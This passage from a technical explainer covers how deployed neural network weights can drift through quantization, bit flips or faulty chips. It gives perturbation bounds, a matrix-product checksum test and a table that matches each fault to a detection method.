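A network's weights can also change after a verifier has approved them. Quantization rounds weights to a smaller set of values to save memory, and a memory error can flip a single bit in a weight.

The rule for following the difference between two networks through their layers also works with norms. If E is a layer's new weight matrix minus its old one, then

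D_ℓ ≤ ‖W_ℓ + E_ℓ‖ × D_{ℓ−1} + ‖E_ℓ‖ × R_{ℓ−1}.

Here D_ℓ is how far the output of layer ℓ can move, starting from D₀ = 0, and R_{ℓ−1} bounds the length of the original input to that layer. A change in the bias adds the length of that change to D_ℓ. The formula holds for the same activations as the product of norms.

In the compressed example network, one hidden weight changes from −1 to −0.9. The matrix E has norm 0.1 because its only nonzero entry is 0.1. The input (1, 2) has length 2.24, so the scores move by at most 0.224 and the margin by at most √2 times that, or 0.32. The margin is 3, so the class can't change.

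We can also combine this with the margin check. Inputs within r of (1, 2) have length at most 2.24 + r, so the new margin stays positive if

3 − 2r − 0.1√2 × (2.24 + r) > 0.

This certifies a radius of 1.25, compared with 1.5 for the original network, and the engineer doesn't have to analyse the new network separately.

For quantization, an engineer could use a worst-case value for ‖E‖. If the allowed weight values are s apart, rounding moves each weight by at most s/2, so ‖E‖ is at most (s/2)√(mn) for an m-by-n matrix. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with s = 0.01, this gives 5. If the rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, the true norm is only about 0.18. It's therefore much better to compute the norm of the actual difference between the two matrices. The bound still loosens with depth, and tools such as VeryDiff can give tighter results. Quantizing the values that pass between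 layers adds further errors that need a separate allowance.

A bit flip changes one weight by some amount d, so ‖E‖ = |d|. How much damage it can do depends on the bit. For a float32 weight of 1:

| Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 1.00000012 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 0.5 |
| Sign | −1 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | Infinity |

Recomputing the layer's norm exposes the infinity but can miss a change of sign. If the first output weight of the example network flips from 1 to −1, the output matrix still has norm 1. The scores at (1, 2) become (−3, 0), so the class changes from 1 to 2. The doubling rule still holds, but the sign-flip relation fails. A checksum of the weight file is simpler and catches any single flipped bit, if the engineer computed the original checksum before the error.

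### Chips that give wrong answers

A checksum of the weight file can't detect a chip that reads the right weights but calculates wrongly. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and found 18 such incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. That is about one incident every 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

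These faults are hard to reproduce. When one faulty GPU ran the same small training program 50 times, only one run gave a different loss. Some faults appear only for numbers in a certain range. Standard diagnostic tests take hours and find only about 70% of faulty GPUs. Running a relation test once before deployment would therefore give little protection.

Lei and colleagues instead check calculations during training, partly with a relation that holds for any matrices A and B:

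(AB)1 = A(B1),

where 1 is a column of ones. Suppose A is the example network's hidden matrix and the columns of B are the inputs (1, 2) and (2, −1). The product AB has rows (3, 1) and (−1, 3), which add up to 4 and 2. For the other side, the rows of B add up to 3 and 1, and multiplying A by (3, 1) also gives (4, 2). If the chip returned 0 instead of 3 in the product, the first row would add up to 1 and the check would fail.

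Testing the relation takes little computation because B1 is a single column. Rounding can also cause a small mismatch, so the system repeats suspicious calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the results bit by bit. The whole system slowed training by 0.86%. After it was deployed, other methods found only one further incident.

This relation can't detect a wrong weight, because A appears on both sides. It also misses two errors in the same row that cancel.

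### Choosing a test for each fault

Finding most of these faults requires comparing the output with an independent answer. A unit test checks one operation, such as a pooling layer, against a known result. A reference implementation can check a whole network, but it must not share the code being checked, and a new model may not have one. Wen and colleagues had no reference implementation for the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so they did not judge those layers.

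Neither test covers the path that a real request takes. To check that path, the engineer has to send stored inputs through the served model and compare its scores with the original model's, using the same batch sizes and hardware that will serve users.

| Fault | Check that can find it | Complementary test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels or badly prepared text | A relation that states the intended behaviour | Compare processed examples with an independent implementation |
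| Fault in the training code | Relations during training, such as equal copies of a weight | Compare one training step with a high-precision reference |
| Stray bias in the exported file | The doubling rule, by test or proof, if the network should have no biases | Compare the exported model's scores with the original's |
| Transposed or missing weights | A relation that the altered function breaks, but not the operator norm if the matrix is transposed | Compare every loaded weight with the original |
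| Inputs in the wrong order | A relation that treats the inputs differently, tested on the deployed program | Send stored inputs with known scores through the served model |
| Inputs on the wrong scale | A relation whose expected outputs depend on the scale | Check the values that reach the first layer |
| Compiler or kernel fault | A relation test on the compiled network, if the fault breaks the relation | Unit tests, and comparison with the uncompiled network |
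| Routing or token-selection fault | Exact rules, such as keeping the most probable token | Run end-to-end comparisons continuously in production |
| Quantization | The weight-change bound or an equivalence proof | Compare both versions on the same inputs |
| Bit flip in a stored weight | A recomputed norm, if the change is large | Compare the file's checksum with the original |
| Faulty chip | The checksum relation for matrix products | Repeat the calculation on another chip |
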